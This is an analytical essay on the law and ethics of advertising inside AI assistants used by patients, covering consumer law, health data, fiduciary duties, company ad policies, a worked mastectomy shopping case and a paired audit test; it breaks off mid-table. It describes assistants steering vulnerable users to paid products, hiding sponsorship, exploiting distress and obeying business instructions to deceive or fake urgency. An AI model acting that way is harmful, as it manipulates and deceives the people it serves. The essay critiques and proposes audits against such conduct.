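A ban in the United States would face a constitutional challenge. In a 1976 case about pharmacists advertising drug prices, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech. Under the test it adopted in 1980, the government may restrict advertising that is lawful and not misleading only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2002 the Court struck down a ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix to order, because the government had not shown that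 milder measures would fail.

Public Citizen replies that drug ads are inherently misleading and so lose this protection. That is hard to accept for an ad that states a drug's benefits and risks accurately. Public Citizen's better argument is that the FDA has tried milder measures for decades and cannot monitor every social media post or AI-generated message.

A ban on advertising drugs to patients would also not cover most of what they shop for. European companies cannot advertise cancer drugs to patients, but they can advertise supplements, private scans and breast forms. The EU's rules also allow general information about a disease, as long as it doesn't refer, even indirectly, to a medicine. A drug company might therefore stay within the law if it paid an assistant to talk more about a condition without naming the company's treatment.

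### Vulnerable people and manipulation

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 offers frightened patients the most direct protection. It forbids traders from using misleading or aggressive practices before, during or after a sale. Courts normally consider how a practice would affect the average consumer. If the trader could foresee that the practice was likely to distort the choices only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", the court considers the average member of that group instead.

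People on chemotherapy fit that description. A husband caring for his wife may not, since he isn't infirm, and a widow in the week after the funeral may not either. Another part of the directive may be more useful for them, because a court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

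This rule can apply to what the assistant itself writes, and it may create more legal risk for the provider than for the capsule maker. The maker does not know who is reading, but the patient told the provider's system about her chemotherapy two sentences earlier. It is unsettled whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has processed. A provider that denied being aware would be claiming that it can use her illness to write a better letter without knowing that she is ill.

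Exploiting a misfortune is only one factor in the test. The practice must also significantly impair her freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. One mild sentence about capsules might not do that, but the clinic assistant that brought up a patient's children at two in the morning would come much closer.

British law now defines vulnerability more broadly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their health or circumstances, so it could cover carers and the bereaved. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

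The US has no general equivalent. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but to prove unfairness it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A patient who cannot tell that advice is paid for cannot reasonably avoid the injury. Substantial injury may be harder to show, because most buyers would lose only the price of a bottle of capsules. But the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, so an assistant's large number of users would help its case.

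Since January 2026, California law has barred AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law applies to what the assistant says and how the company advertises it, but it would not stop a system that is clearly an AI from promoting capsules.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It took effect in February 2025 and covers both the company that supplies the system and the one that uses it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to what an assistant tells users, and it could also apply to software that chooses which ad to show.

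The list does not include illness. The European Commission's guidance, which does not bind courts, defines disability as a long-term impairment that hinders someone from taking part in society on equal terms. A woman with lasting nerve damage from chemotherapy might qualify, but one with a frightening test result would not. The guidance includes some temporary situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but excludes loneliness and similar troubles that could affect anyone. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques has no such list, so it may protect more patients.

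Both bans apply only if the harm is significant. Abandoning chemotherapy because of the capsules would qualify, but for most people wasting €30 on them would not. A patient who spends €30 a month out of disability benefits falls somewhere in between, and neither the courts nor the guidance has settled whether her loss is significant.

#### The Digital Services Act and its proposed successor rules

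Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It gives patients limited protection because it excludes practices that the 2005 directive already covers and applies only to services that make users' content available to the public. A private conversation with an assistant does not clearly meet that last requirement. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the Commission is still assessing how the act applies to AI agents and that two Italian authorities disagree about it. Even if the Commission classified an assistant as a search engine, that would not bring it under Article 25, which covers only online platforms.

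On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed to close this gap with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article. Several of the changes would matter to patients.

| Proposed rule | What it would mean for the woman on chemotherapy |
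|---|---|
| A new definition of vulnerable consumers, which includes any misfortune grave enough to impair judgment | Fear, grief and caring for someone ill could count as well as her illness. |
| A ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces for all traders | It would cover assistants, though a court may have to decide whether a sentence of advice is part of an "interface". |
| A ban on targeting ads with profiles built from health data | The provider could not use such a profile to choose an ad for her. |
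| Limits on personalised prices for people the trader knows are vulnerable | A shop could not use her profile to set a price that is likely to harm her. |

The new definition is better suited to medical vulnerability, but it may give less protection to people with short illnesses. It replaces "physical infirmity" with "disability", so they would have to show that their illness was grave enough to impair their judgment. The blog also points out that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, which the proposal omits.

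Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that, under the proposed act, a company offering a shopping agent that can make contracts would have to let the user choose whether the agent asks before every purchase, only before certain kinds, or never. A duty to inform users is meant to keep these agents from becoming "double agents" that also work for sellers. An assistant that recommends products but cannot buy them would fall outside these particular rules.

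Reactions to the proposal have been mixed. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch, a law professor whose work on AI agents the Commission drew on, calls it the largest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises a digital rights group, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Her criticism is persuasive here, since a patient exhausted by treatment is unlikely to study an agent's settings.

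In May, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, suggested a more general rule that would make exploiting people's "digital vulnerability" itself a breach of a trader's professional duties. This would put more of the burden on the trader.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text. It would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and Busch and colleagues cite a timetable in which it is fully binding by 2030 at the latest. The Commission could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases.

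### Undisclosed payment

The assistant's failure to mention the payment is probably the easiest part of the example to prosecute, because a regulator would not have to show that the capsules are useless or that the patient is vulnerable.

In the US, an undisclosed payment can make a recommendation deceptive if knowing about it would affect how people judge the advice. The FTC's guides on endorsements require advertisers and endorsers to disclose such connections. A language model may not fit the guides' description of an endorser, which is a person, group or institution, or something that appears to be one. But its provider is an institution, and users might reasonably take the model's reply as the provider's opinion. FTC staff wrote in a 2023 blog post that people should know if a chatbot's reply steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

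In 2020 the operators of LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that they sold places in rankings they had described as objective. An assistant that took money to put one brand at the top of a comparison table would be doing much the same. A 2024 FTC rule also forbids companies from presenting a website or organisation they control as an independent reviewer of their own products. This could affect a provider that recommends its own pharmacy.

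FTC guidance says that a disclosure fails if a significant minority of consumers are still misled, and that online disclosures should be unavoidable, which rules out hiding them behind a link. The on-screen disclosure that Tang and colleagues tested would probably fail under this guidance, because so many participants overlooked the ads. But a clear label might pass even if it barely changes what people buy, as in the book experiment, because the rule concerns what they understand.

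European law bans two relevant practices in all circumstances. A trader may not use paid "editorial content in the media" to promote a product without making the payment clear, or return search results without disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. Neither ban fits the example perfectly, because a private reply may not count as editorial content in the media, and the woman was not searching for anything when the assistant mentioned the capsules. The ban on undisclosed paid rankings would be much easier to apply if she had asked which vitamins to buy.

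The provider would still find it hard to avoid liability. The 2005 directive also treats hiding the commercial purpose of a practice as misleading when doing so is likely to affect the consumer's decision. Another EU law requires online services to make commercial communications clearly identifiable and to show on whose behalf they appear. These rules apply to both a sentence in the assistant's answer and an ad beside it, and the maker could be liable along with the provider. British law contains similar duties, and the ASA's code requires ads to be obviously identifiable.

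The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to label each paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Its definition of an influencer covers traders who use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. The drafters presumably had people in mind, but it would be odd to require these labels from a fitness blogger who is paid to mention capsules and not from an AI assistant with far more users.

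### Health data

The assistant mentioned the capsules because the woman had mentioned chemotherapy. Using that information could be illegal even if the claim were true and well labelled.

The FTC brought its two best-known cases of this kind in 2023. It alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescriptions, had shared users' medications and health conditions with companies such as Facebook and Google after promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million over similar allegations, including that it shared email addresses with Facebook and Snapchat, which revealed that the people they belonged to had sought therapy.

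Both cases concerned companies that sent data to outsiders. A provider can avoid this by keeping the chat private and choosing the sponsored product itself, as OpenAI says it does with ads. The capsule maker then learns nothing about the woman unless she clicks. The cases would matter if the provider had promised not to use health conversations for advertising and used them anyway, because the FTC could call the broken promise deceptive.

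Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by restricting what a company does with the data internally. It covers most information that reveals someone's past, present or future health, including what a company infers from other data. Inferring breast cancer from a search for front-buttoning pyjamas would count. A company needs consent to collect such data, unless collecting it is necessary for a service the person requested. It needs separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it.

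The woman asked for a letter to her employer. The provider had to process the word "chemotherapy" to write it, but not to promote vitamins. If she lives in Washington, she would have a good argument that the promotion needed her separate consent, and the act lets her sue the provider herself. She would have a weaker claim against the maker, which never saw her data. Courts have not settled how the act applies when a company collects a single piece of information for one purpose and immediately uses it for another.

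European data protection law treats health data as a special category that a company generally needs explicit consent to use for advertising. The Digital Services Act also bans platforms from using profiles based on such data to target ads, though the Act may not cover AI assistants.

Utah's 2025 act on mental-health chatbots is the law that comes closest to the example. It prohibits a company from advertising a product in conversation with a user unless the chatbot clearly identifies the ad and discloses any sponsorship. Even with these disclosures, the company may not use what the user has typed to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still suggest that someone see a therapist. The state can seek $2,500 for each violation.

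Utah's law covers what the assistant itself says, makes the company behind the chatbot responsible, and requires no proof that the user was misled. But it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can treat or help manage a mental health condition. It probably does not cover a general assistant writing a letter to an employer. If the woman spent the next hour telling the same assistant how frightened she was, her lawyer could try to argue that it had become a chatbot the law covers. Extending the law to conversations about physical illness would need only a small change in the definition, but a provider would then have to recognise those conversations reliably.

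### Who answers for the sentence

The same six words about vitamin capsules can have quite different legal consequences depending on how they reached her screen.

| How the claim got there | The maker | The provider | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker paid for a mention in the reply. | Liable for an unproven claim, and usually for the missing label | Probably liable for the missing label, and perhaps for the claim | What the provider should have known about the claim |
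| The maker bought a labelled ad below the reply. | Liable for the claim | Mainly responsible for labelling and for its use of health data | Whether choosing the ad because of her illness exploits her |
| The provider owns the brand. | Same company as the provider | Liable as the seller | How clearly it must disclose that it owns the brand |
| The model repeated the maker's web page and nobody paid. | Liable for its web page | Often outside advertising law | Whether an unpaid answer is a commercial practice at all |

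American providers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what others publish on them. This defence would be much stronger for an ad below the assistant's reply than for a sentence the provider's own model composed. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection. The courts have not settled the question, which would be especially difficult if a model copied a manufacturer's sentence word for word.

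The law is hardest to apply when nobody has paid for the answer. The woman reads the same unsupported claim and may buy the same capsules, but there is no sponsor to disclose and perhaps no advertisement. If the capsules made her ill, she could sue for negligence. In the EU, a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect. A provider could still argue that bad information is not a defect in the software. If the capsules simply did nothing, she could not use the directive to recover the €30 she paid, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

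## What loyalty to a sick user requires

A provider can obey all of these laws and still earn more when a patient chooses badly. A duty of loyalty is stricter, requiring anyone entrusted with another person's interests to put those interests before their own. Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe this duty to the people they serve. People disagree about whether an assistant's provider should owe it, and whether a provider that owed it could still sell ads.

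### Providers as fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who owes a legal duty of loyalty. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies become fiduciaries when people use their AI assistants over a long period.

The argument starts from the provider's control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The user is vulnerable to these choices because she cannot inspect the training or monitoring behind them. She also relies on the provider more as she confides in the assistant and it adapts to her. To be her fiduciary, the provider must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in her interest, since an employer has similar power over employees without being their fiduciary. Lange finds that undertaking in the product's design. An assistant that shows concern for the user's recovery and invites her to confide in it presents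 itself as working for her, and a disclaimer in the terms of service may not cancel that undertaking.

Lange derives four duties from this relationship. For a woman choosing a breast form, they would mean roughly the following:

- Loyalty: the provider must not let its income from breast forms decide which one the assistant recommends.
- Care: it must look for harm that individual users cannot see, such as many women buying heavy forms before their scars have healed.
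- Good faith: it must not change the assistant for purposes she never agreed to.
- Candour: it must tell her what she needs to know to protect herself, and tell her again when something important changes.

Lange also argues that a conflict of interest can breach loyalty even if it harms nobody. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict. This argument suits credence goods well, because a woman who cannot tell whether she bought the right breast form could never prove harm but could show that the provider took a commission.

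It is less clear when earning money becomes a breach. Lange accepts that a loyal provider can make a profit as long as it does not put its own interests above the user's. A strict reading of that condition would rule out every commission, and a looser one only those that affect the advice. Lange's order of remedies helps by requiring the provider to eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting its judgment, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. A provider could eliminate the conflict that commissions create by charging users a flat fee instead. A company that owns both the assistant and a pharmacy would find elimination harder, but it could keep pharmacy sales staff out of decisions about what the assistant recommends.

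Lange's theory covers extended use, so it would apply to a general assistant that a patient has used for months and told a great deal about herself, but it might not apply to a pharmacy's pop-up chat that she uses once, on the night she leaves hospital. The pop-up may be more likely to sell her something, so a law based on this theory would need a separate rule for brief encounters.

#### Where the idea came from, and its critics

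Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case for treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that people depend on these companies much as they depend on doctors and lawyers, because they reveal sensitive information and cannot monitor what happens to it. Part of his aim was constitutional, since American courts often protect the use of information as speech but let the state stop a doctor from exploiting a patient's secrets. The duties he proposed were modest, and a company could still sell ads if it did not win people's trust and then use their information against them.

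In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty that would forbid companies from processing data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because this duty covers design as well as data, it could apply to an assistant that keeps a patient's diagnosis private but uses it to time a sales pitch.

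The main objection comes from Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders. If the company profits when users stay longer, reveal more and click on ads, its directors cannot easily be loyal to both shareholders and users. Doctors may be tempted to order unnecessary tests, but most do not earn their living by letting companies advertise to their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make weak rules look strong and distract from tougher measures, such as restricting the business model.

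Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders do not allow a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. His reply works for a duty set by statute, but not for a voluntary promise, which directors can drop when money runs short. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more room to favour patients, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

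Lange responds to Khan and Pozen by covering fewer relationships than Balkin did and by requiring changes inside the company, such as separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant. Lange also answers the worry that the theory distracts from regulation by presenting the two as complements. But a company whose income depends on steering users would still have to give up some of that income, and its shareholders would object.

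### Ads kept apart from answers

Supporters of advertising argue that a provider can sell ads and still serve patients well if it keeps the two apart. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Ads should support the company's mission by widening access, and they must not influence answers. Conversations stay private from advertisers. Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid ads. OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue. Labels and limits on where ads may appear also help separate ads from answers.

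This is a stricter standard for the answer than some researchers have proposed. *Advertising in AI systems* suggests that a reply with paid content should satisfy

U(reply with ads) ≥ α · U(reply without ads),

where U measures how useful the reply is and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, sponsorship may cost the user a tenth of the reply's usefulness. A loyal adviser could not accept any α below 1. If OpenAI keeps its promise, it meets that standard automatically, because the reply is the same with or without an ad. The formula leaves out what happens next, however. A perfect reply about swollen arms can sit above an ad that leads the woman to waste $90 on a sleeve.

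The best argument for ads is that they pay for people who cannot subscribe. *Monetizing Intelligence* examines this with a model of a single company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising in each plan. Let θ be how much a consumer values quality. Without ads, the company offers useful service only to consumers for whom

θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ) > 0,

where F(θ) is the share of consumers with a value of θ or less, and f is the density of consumers at that value. The subtracted term reflects the revenue the company risks when it improves a cheap plan, because keener customers may switch to it.

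If θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the condition becomes 2θ − 1 > 0, so the half of consumers with θ below 0.5 get nothing useful even though they value the service. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of quality also brings in 0.4 of advertising revenue and that the ads bother nobody. The condition becomes 2θ − 1 + 0.4 > 0, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and a fifth of all consumers gain a useful service.

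In the full model, ads make the service less useful. Some people on fully ad-supported plans benefit, while those who see fewer ads or none lose. The company makes its middle plans worse, which lets it charge more for an unchanged ad-free plan. A moderate cap on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either unlimited ads or a complete ban.

θ reflects what people will pay, which may have little to do with what patients need. A woman who has stopped work for chemotherapy may be unable to afford a subscription, yet need a good assistant more than most people do. Banning ads everywhere could leave her without one.

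But ads can pay for her access without appearing in her health conversations. Health was the main subject of about a tenth of the conversations in the Rutgers University data. If those conversations earn a proportionate share of ad revenue, keeping ads out of them would cost a provider about 10% of that revenue, or somewhat more if health advertisers pay well. In January, OpenAI planned to exclude health topics, so it evidently thought it could test ads without them. The access argument is therefore much stronger for ads next to recipes and holiday plans than for ads next to a question about compression sleeves.

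Users also have to take the separation on trust. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users cannot check whether training has tilted the model's answers towards certain products. It calls for independent audits and strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model. Even unfounded doubts can make the service worse. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. A patient who hides her diagnosis for this reason will get worse advice.

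### No ads at all

Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, even separate, labelled ones. *Claude is a space to think*, which the company published in February 2026, uses a user who has trouble sleeping as its main example. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and conditions in the bedroom, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

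Anthropic gives three reasons for excluding even ads that are kept separate from the assistant's answers. People tell an assistant more than they tell a search engine, often about sensitive matters. Ads give a company a reason to prolong conversations, when the most useful one may be short. And advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's April decision to allow ads with general medical questions fits that last prediction.

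Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a much larger free audience. It also uses the refusal to attract customers. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes an Anthropic campaign before the Super Bowl with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The argument could still be right, but patients should treat it as both a statement of principle and an argument from a competitor.

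The promise also has limits. Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy, which leaves it free to do so. It plans to let Claude handle purchases and bookings if the user starts them. That would rule out Claude suggesting vitamin capsules unprompted. But Anthropic does not mention commissions in the statement, and a woman who asks Claude to buy a breast form has started the purchase herself. If Anthropic took a percentage of the price, it would have a conflict of interest even though Claude showed no ads.

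Subscriptions create a milder conflict. A provider that depends on renewals gains if a worried patient feels she cannot manage without the assistant, even if she would do better to ring a friend. Lange's theory covers this conflict because it applies to any interest in keeping users engaged, with or without advertisers.

### What a business may ask of the model

Many patients will use these models through a shop's or clinic's own assistant, where promises about ads in ChatGPT or the Claude app do not apply. The business writes the system prompt, and the model's developer decides which instructions the model should refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their rules for such refusals.

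*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for Claude. Claude should generally follow a business's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, even if the business doesn't explain it. A business can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should not deceive users in ways that could harm them, withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them with false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. It should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

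OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the highest authority to OpenAI's own fixed rules, followed by its system messages, then instructions from the developer (the business building on the model), and then those from the user. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" on the grounds that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI makes stronger promises for its own products, saying that it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity and that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue.

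The next table applies these rules to a shop that sells breast forms. Several entries are matters of interpretation.

| The shop's instruction | Under Anthropic's rules | Under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss only our own products. | Acceptable, if the model tells her what it cannot help with | Acceptable |
| Say that the $300 form is the best for everyone. | Unacceptable, because it deceives her at her expense | Possibly acceptable as an explicit override, unless it breaks the law |
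| Say that only two are left, even if there are more. | Unacceptable, as false urgency | Probably unacceptable, under OpenAI's commitments against manipulation and illegal conduct |
| Do not mention insurance. | Unclear, because silence could cost her $200 or more | Probably acceptable |

Anthropic's rules protect a patient more explicitly than OpenAI's when a business's interests conflict with hers. OpenAI's reliance on competition works less well for credence goods, because a patient who never learns that the advice was bad has no reason to switch to another assistant. OpenAI revised its rules in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to developers' authority, only others such as guidance on teenagers and false premises.

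Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way. In the book experiment, a direct instruction to persuade shoppers worked about equally well on both companies' models.

### The mastectomy case, worked through

None of the three positions specifies what an assistant should write when a woman asks for a bra and a breast form. Seven fairly simple duties would cover most of what it should do: ask what she needs before naming a product, mention any cheaper or free option, mention insurance, say who pays, avoid using distress to sell, accept a refusal, and refer her to a clinician when necessary.

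Suppose the woman had her mastectomy five weeks ago. She lives in the United States, has health insurance through her employer and can spend about $150. The assistant can find a $100 breast form and a $300 one, and its provider earns a 4% commission on either.

#### Need before product

The assistant should ask three questions that could change its answer. The first is whether her surgeon or nurse has said she can wear a weighted form, since women usually wait until the scar has healed, often for six weeks or more. The second is whether she plans to have reconstructive surgery soon, because she may then need a form for only a few months. The third is what she wants the form for. She may want to swim in it, wear it only to work, or try going without one, as some women prefer.

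She replies that nobody has cleared her for a weighted form, that she has not decided about reconstruction, and that she mainly wants to feel comfortable at work. She therefore needs a soft bra and a light temporary form, not either of the silicone forms yet.

#### The cheaper or free option

Hospitals often give patients a soft temporary breast form, and volunteers for the American charity Knitted Knockers make knitted ones and give them away. An assistant that searches only shops will miss both, because neither has a price or pays a commission. In the UK, an assistant should also tell the patient that the National Health Service supplies breast forms for free.

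#### Insurance

The Women's Health and Cancer Rights Act of 1998 requires most private plans to cover breast forms. According to the US Department of Labor's *Your Rights After A Mastectomy*, a plan that covers mastectomies must also cover reconstruction and treatment of physical complications, including lymphoedema, the swelling that a compression sleeve can help control. The law also applies to individual policies and to women who had a mastectomy for reasons other than cancer. Some church and government plans may be exempt.

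The plan can still charge the woman its usual deductible, the amount she pays each year before insurance contributes, and her usual share of the cost after that. Suppose her operation has already used up the deductible and her share is 20%. The $300 form would then cost her $60 through the plan, while the $100 form would cost her $100 from an ordinary shop. An assistant that compared only shop prices would recommend the form that costs her more. If her deductible resets in January, she may also save money by getting the form in December, provided she has healed by then.

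The assistant does not need to know the patient's policy in detail. It can tell her that her plan probably has to cover the breast form and suggest that she ask the insurer which suppliers it accepts, whether she needs a prescription, and whether it pays for bras, which the Department of Labor's guide does not mention. Medicare covers both the form and a post-surgical bra, so an older woman on Medicare would get a different answer about bras.

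#### Who pays

The assistant should say, next to the recommendation, that its provider earns 4% if she buys from this shop and nothing if she uses her insurer's supplier. She could not learn from a bare "Sponsored" label that the provider earns nothing from the free option. The app could display this disclosure instead of relying on the model to write it. That might also ease the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found when advisers disclosed their own conflicts of interest.

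#### Distress and refusal

Partway through, she writes that her husband has not seen her without a shirt since the operation. The assistant should not recommend a product in its reply. It could say that many couples find this hard and that her breast-care nurse will have heard it before. A lace bra might well help her, and the assistant can discuss one if she asks, but suggesting one then would use her distress to make a sale.

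She then says she will think about it. The assistant can offer to save the list, and should let the conversation end there. It should not hint at one more thing she ought to see or send a reminder about the bra the next morning. If she comes back and wants the $300 form immediately, without dealing with the insurer, the assistant should also accept her refusal of the cheaper route.

#### A clinician when needed

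If she mentions that the skin around the scar is hot and red, the assistant should stop discussing products and tell her to ring her surgical team that day. If she cannot reach the team, a provider that owns a clinic can offer that clinic instead. For the permanent form, she should see a trained fitter, because weight and shape are far easier to judge in person than over chat.

By the end she has a free temporary form, a $40 bra and a plan to get the permanent form for about $60. The provider has earned $1.60 from the bra instead of $12 from a $300 form. Across many patients, that difference gives a company a strong reason not to adopt these duties unless its competitors must too.

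### Where the views give different answers

All three positions would condemn a secret payment that changed the recommendation. They disagree about more ordinary arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fiduciary view | Separation view | No-advertising view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled bra ad appears below a general question about soft bras. | Acceptable only if ad income cannot influence how the provider designs the assistant | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
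| The provider takes a commission on a purchase the user requested. | A conflict to eliminate or neutralise, even if the advice was good | Acceptable if the commission does not affect the answer | Unclear in Anthropic's statement |
| An ad-free assistant is designed to maximise renewals. | A conflict | No objection based on ads | No objection based on ads |
| Without ads, a poor patient would lose access. | Does not settle the question, since the duties protect existing users | A strong reason to allow ads | A cost to reduce with free plans and discounts |

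The best policy for patients combines parts of each approach. A provider could fund free access with ads in ordinary conversations but keep them out of every conversation about health, including general questions. It could also refuse commissions on health products, or charge the same fee whatever the user decides. The provider would lose some income and patients would miss a few useful ads, but software would not have to judge who is ill enough to deserve protection.

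### Objections

#### Paternalism

A loyal assistant could easily start to nag. A woman who has spent months following doctors' orders may just want to buy a bra, without more advice. Askell and colleagues warn against needless caveats, moralising and condescension about what users can handle. They suggest imagining one journalist writing about harm done by AI assistants and another writing about preachy assistants, and looking for a reply that neither could use as an example.

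Lange's duty of good faith limits paternalism by the provider. In one of Lange's examples, a company makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it believes this is good for them. The company announces the change and expects to lose money from it, so it satisfies loyalty and candour. But it has still imposed its own idea of what is good for users without their agreement. Lange would ask the company to document a stronger justification and, where possible, let users choose.

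The seven duties mostly avoid this problem because they add information and leave the decision to the patient. The questions about need are the most intrusive, so the assistant should ask only those that could change its answer and let the patient skip any of them. A provider that wanted to block all supplement purchases by people with cancer would need a much better reason, such as a dangerous interaction.

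#### Stigma

Treating patients as fragile can insult them, and it requires the provider to identify which users are patients. Lange acknowledges that the duty of care raises a related problem, because a provider must watch users more closely to detect harms they cannot see, and this gives it more power over them.

Most of the duties can depend on the product instead of the person. Anyone who asks for a breast form or a compression sleeve could get the same insurance information and commission disclosure, whether she has cancer or is shopping for her sister. This also protects people who keep an illness private. A runner buying a compression sleeve would have to read one irrelevant sentence, which is a minor inconvenience. Only the rule about distress depends on the user's state, and a good shop assistant already follows it without asking for a diagnosis.

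#### Withholding useful products

An assistant that avoids selling may fail to mention something that would help. In the earlier model of a commissioned adviser, the premium product gains or loses the user $100, and perfectly loyal advice is worth $25 per user on average. An adviser with a $40 commission still delivers $21 of that, while one that never mentions the premium product delivers nothing.

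Users therefore lose more than six times as much from silence as from the biased advice. The comparison depends on the numbers, since with a $100 commission the adviser would recommend the product to everyone and users would lose the whole $25. It also assumes that users would not hear of the product elsewhere. But it shows why loyalty cannot mean recommending as little as possible. If a lighter, more expensive form would relieve a woman's sore shoulder, a loyal assistant should bring it up even if she has not asked, whether or not the provider earns from it.

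#### The clinician's plan

Sometimes the user wants something her clinician has advised against. Suppose the woman's nurse told her to wait another two weeks before wearing a weighted form, but she wants to wear one to her daughter's wedding on Saturday. A loyal assistant would neither enforce the nurse's instructions nor ignore them to complete a sale. The nurse made the plan for the woman's benefit, and the woman presumably still wants to heal.

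The assistant could tell her that a weighted form may rub the scar, suggest padding the soft one to match her dress, and encourage her to ask the nurse whether wearing the weighted one for a few hours would be safe. If she decides to wear it for the ceremony, that is her choice. But if she wants a supplement that could interfere with chemotherapy, the harm could be serious and she may not be able to judge it, so a shopping agent should refuse to buy it until she has checked with her oncology team. The assistant should not contact the clinician without her permission in either case.

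Automatically deferring to clinicians would also be a mistake, because they can have conflicts of interest. A surgeon may own a share in the shop down the corridor, and a hospital may instruct its assistant to recommend only the hospital's supplier. American law requires insurance plans to provide mastectomy benefits in a manner determined in consultation with both the doctor and the patient. An assistant can help the patient prepare for that conversation by listing what she wants from a breast form, what each option would cost her and which questions only her doctor can answer.

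## How loyalty could be audited

A patient cannot check an assistant's promise of loyalty from her own conversation, because she sees only one answer. An auditor can ask the same question many times, with the assistant's commercial deals switched on and off, and compare the answers. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but getting the access needed to switch off the deals is much harder.

### The paired test, step by step

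Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a sponsorship deal changes which breast form an assistant recommends. The auditor writes a case, such as a woman five weeks after a mastectomy with $150 to spend, and has the assistant answer it once with the sponsorship in place and once without. The model, the settings, the wording, and the list and order of products stay the same. The auditor repeats this with many other cases, ideally picking the sponsor at random each time so that the result doesn't depend on one famous brand.

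In most pairs the assistant will recommend the same form both times. The informative pairs are the ones that switch. Let b be the number that switch towards the paid option when the money is present, c the number that switch away from it, and n the total number of pairs. The steering effect is

(b − c)/n.

Here is an example with 1,000 pairs.

| | With the deal: paid form | With the deal: another form |
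|---|---|---|
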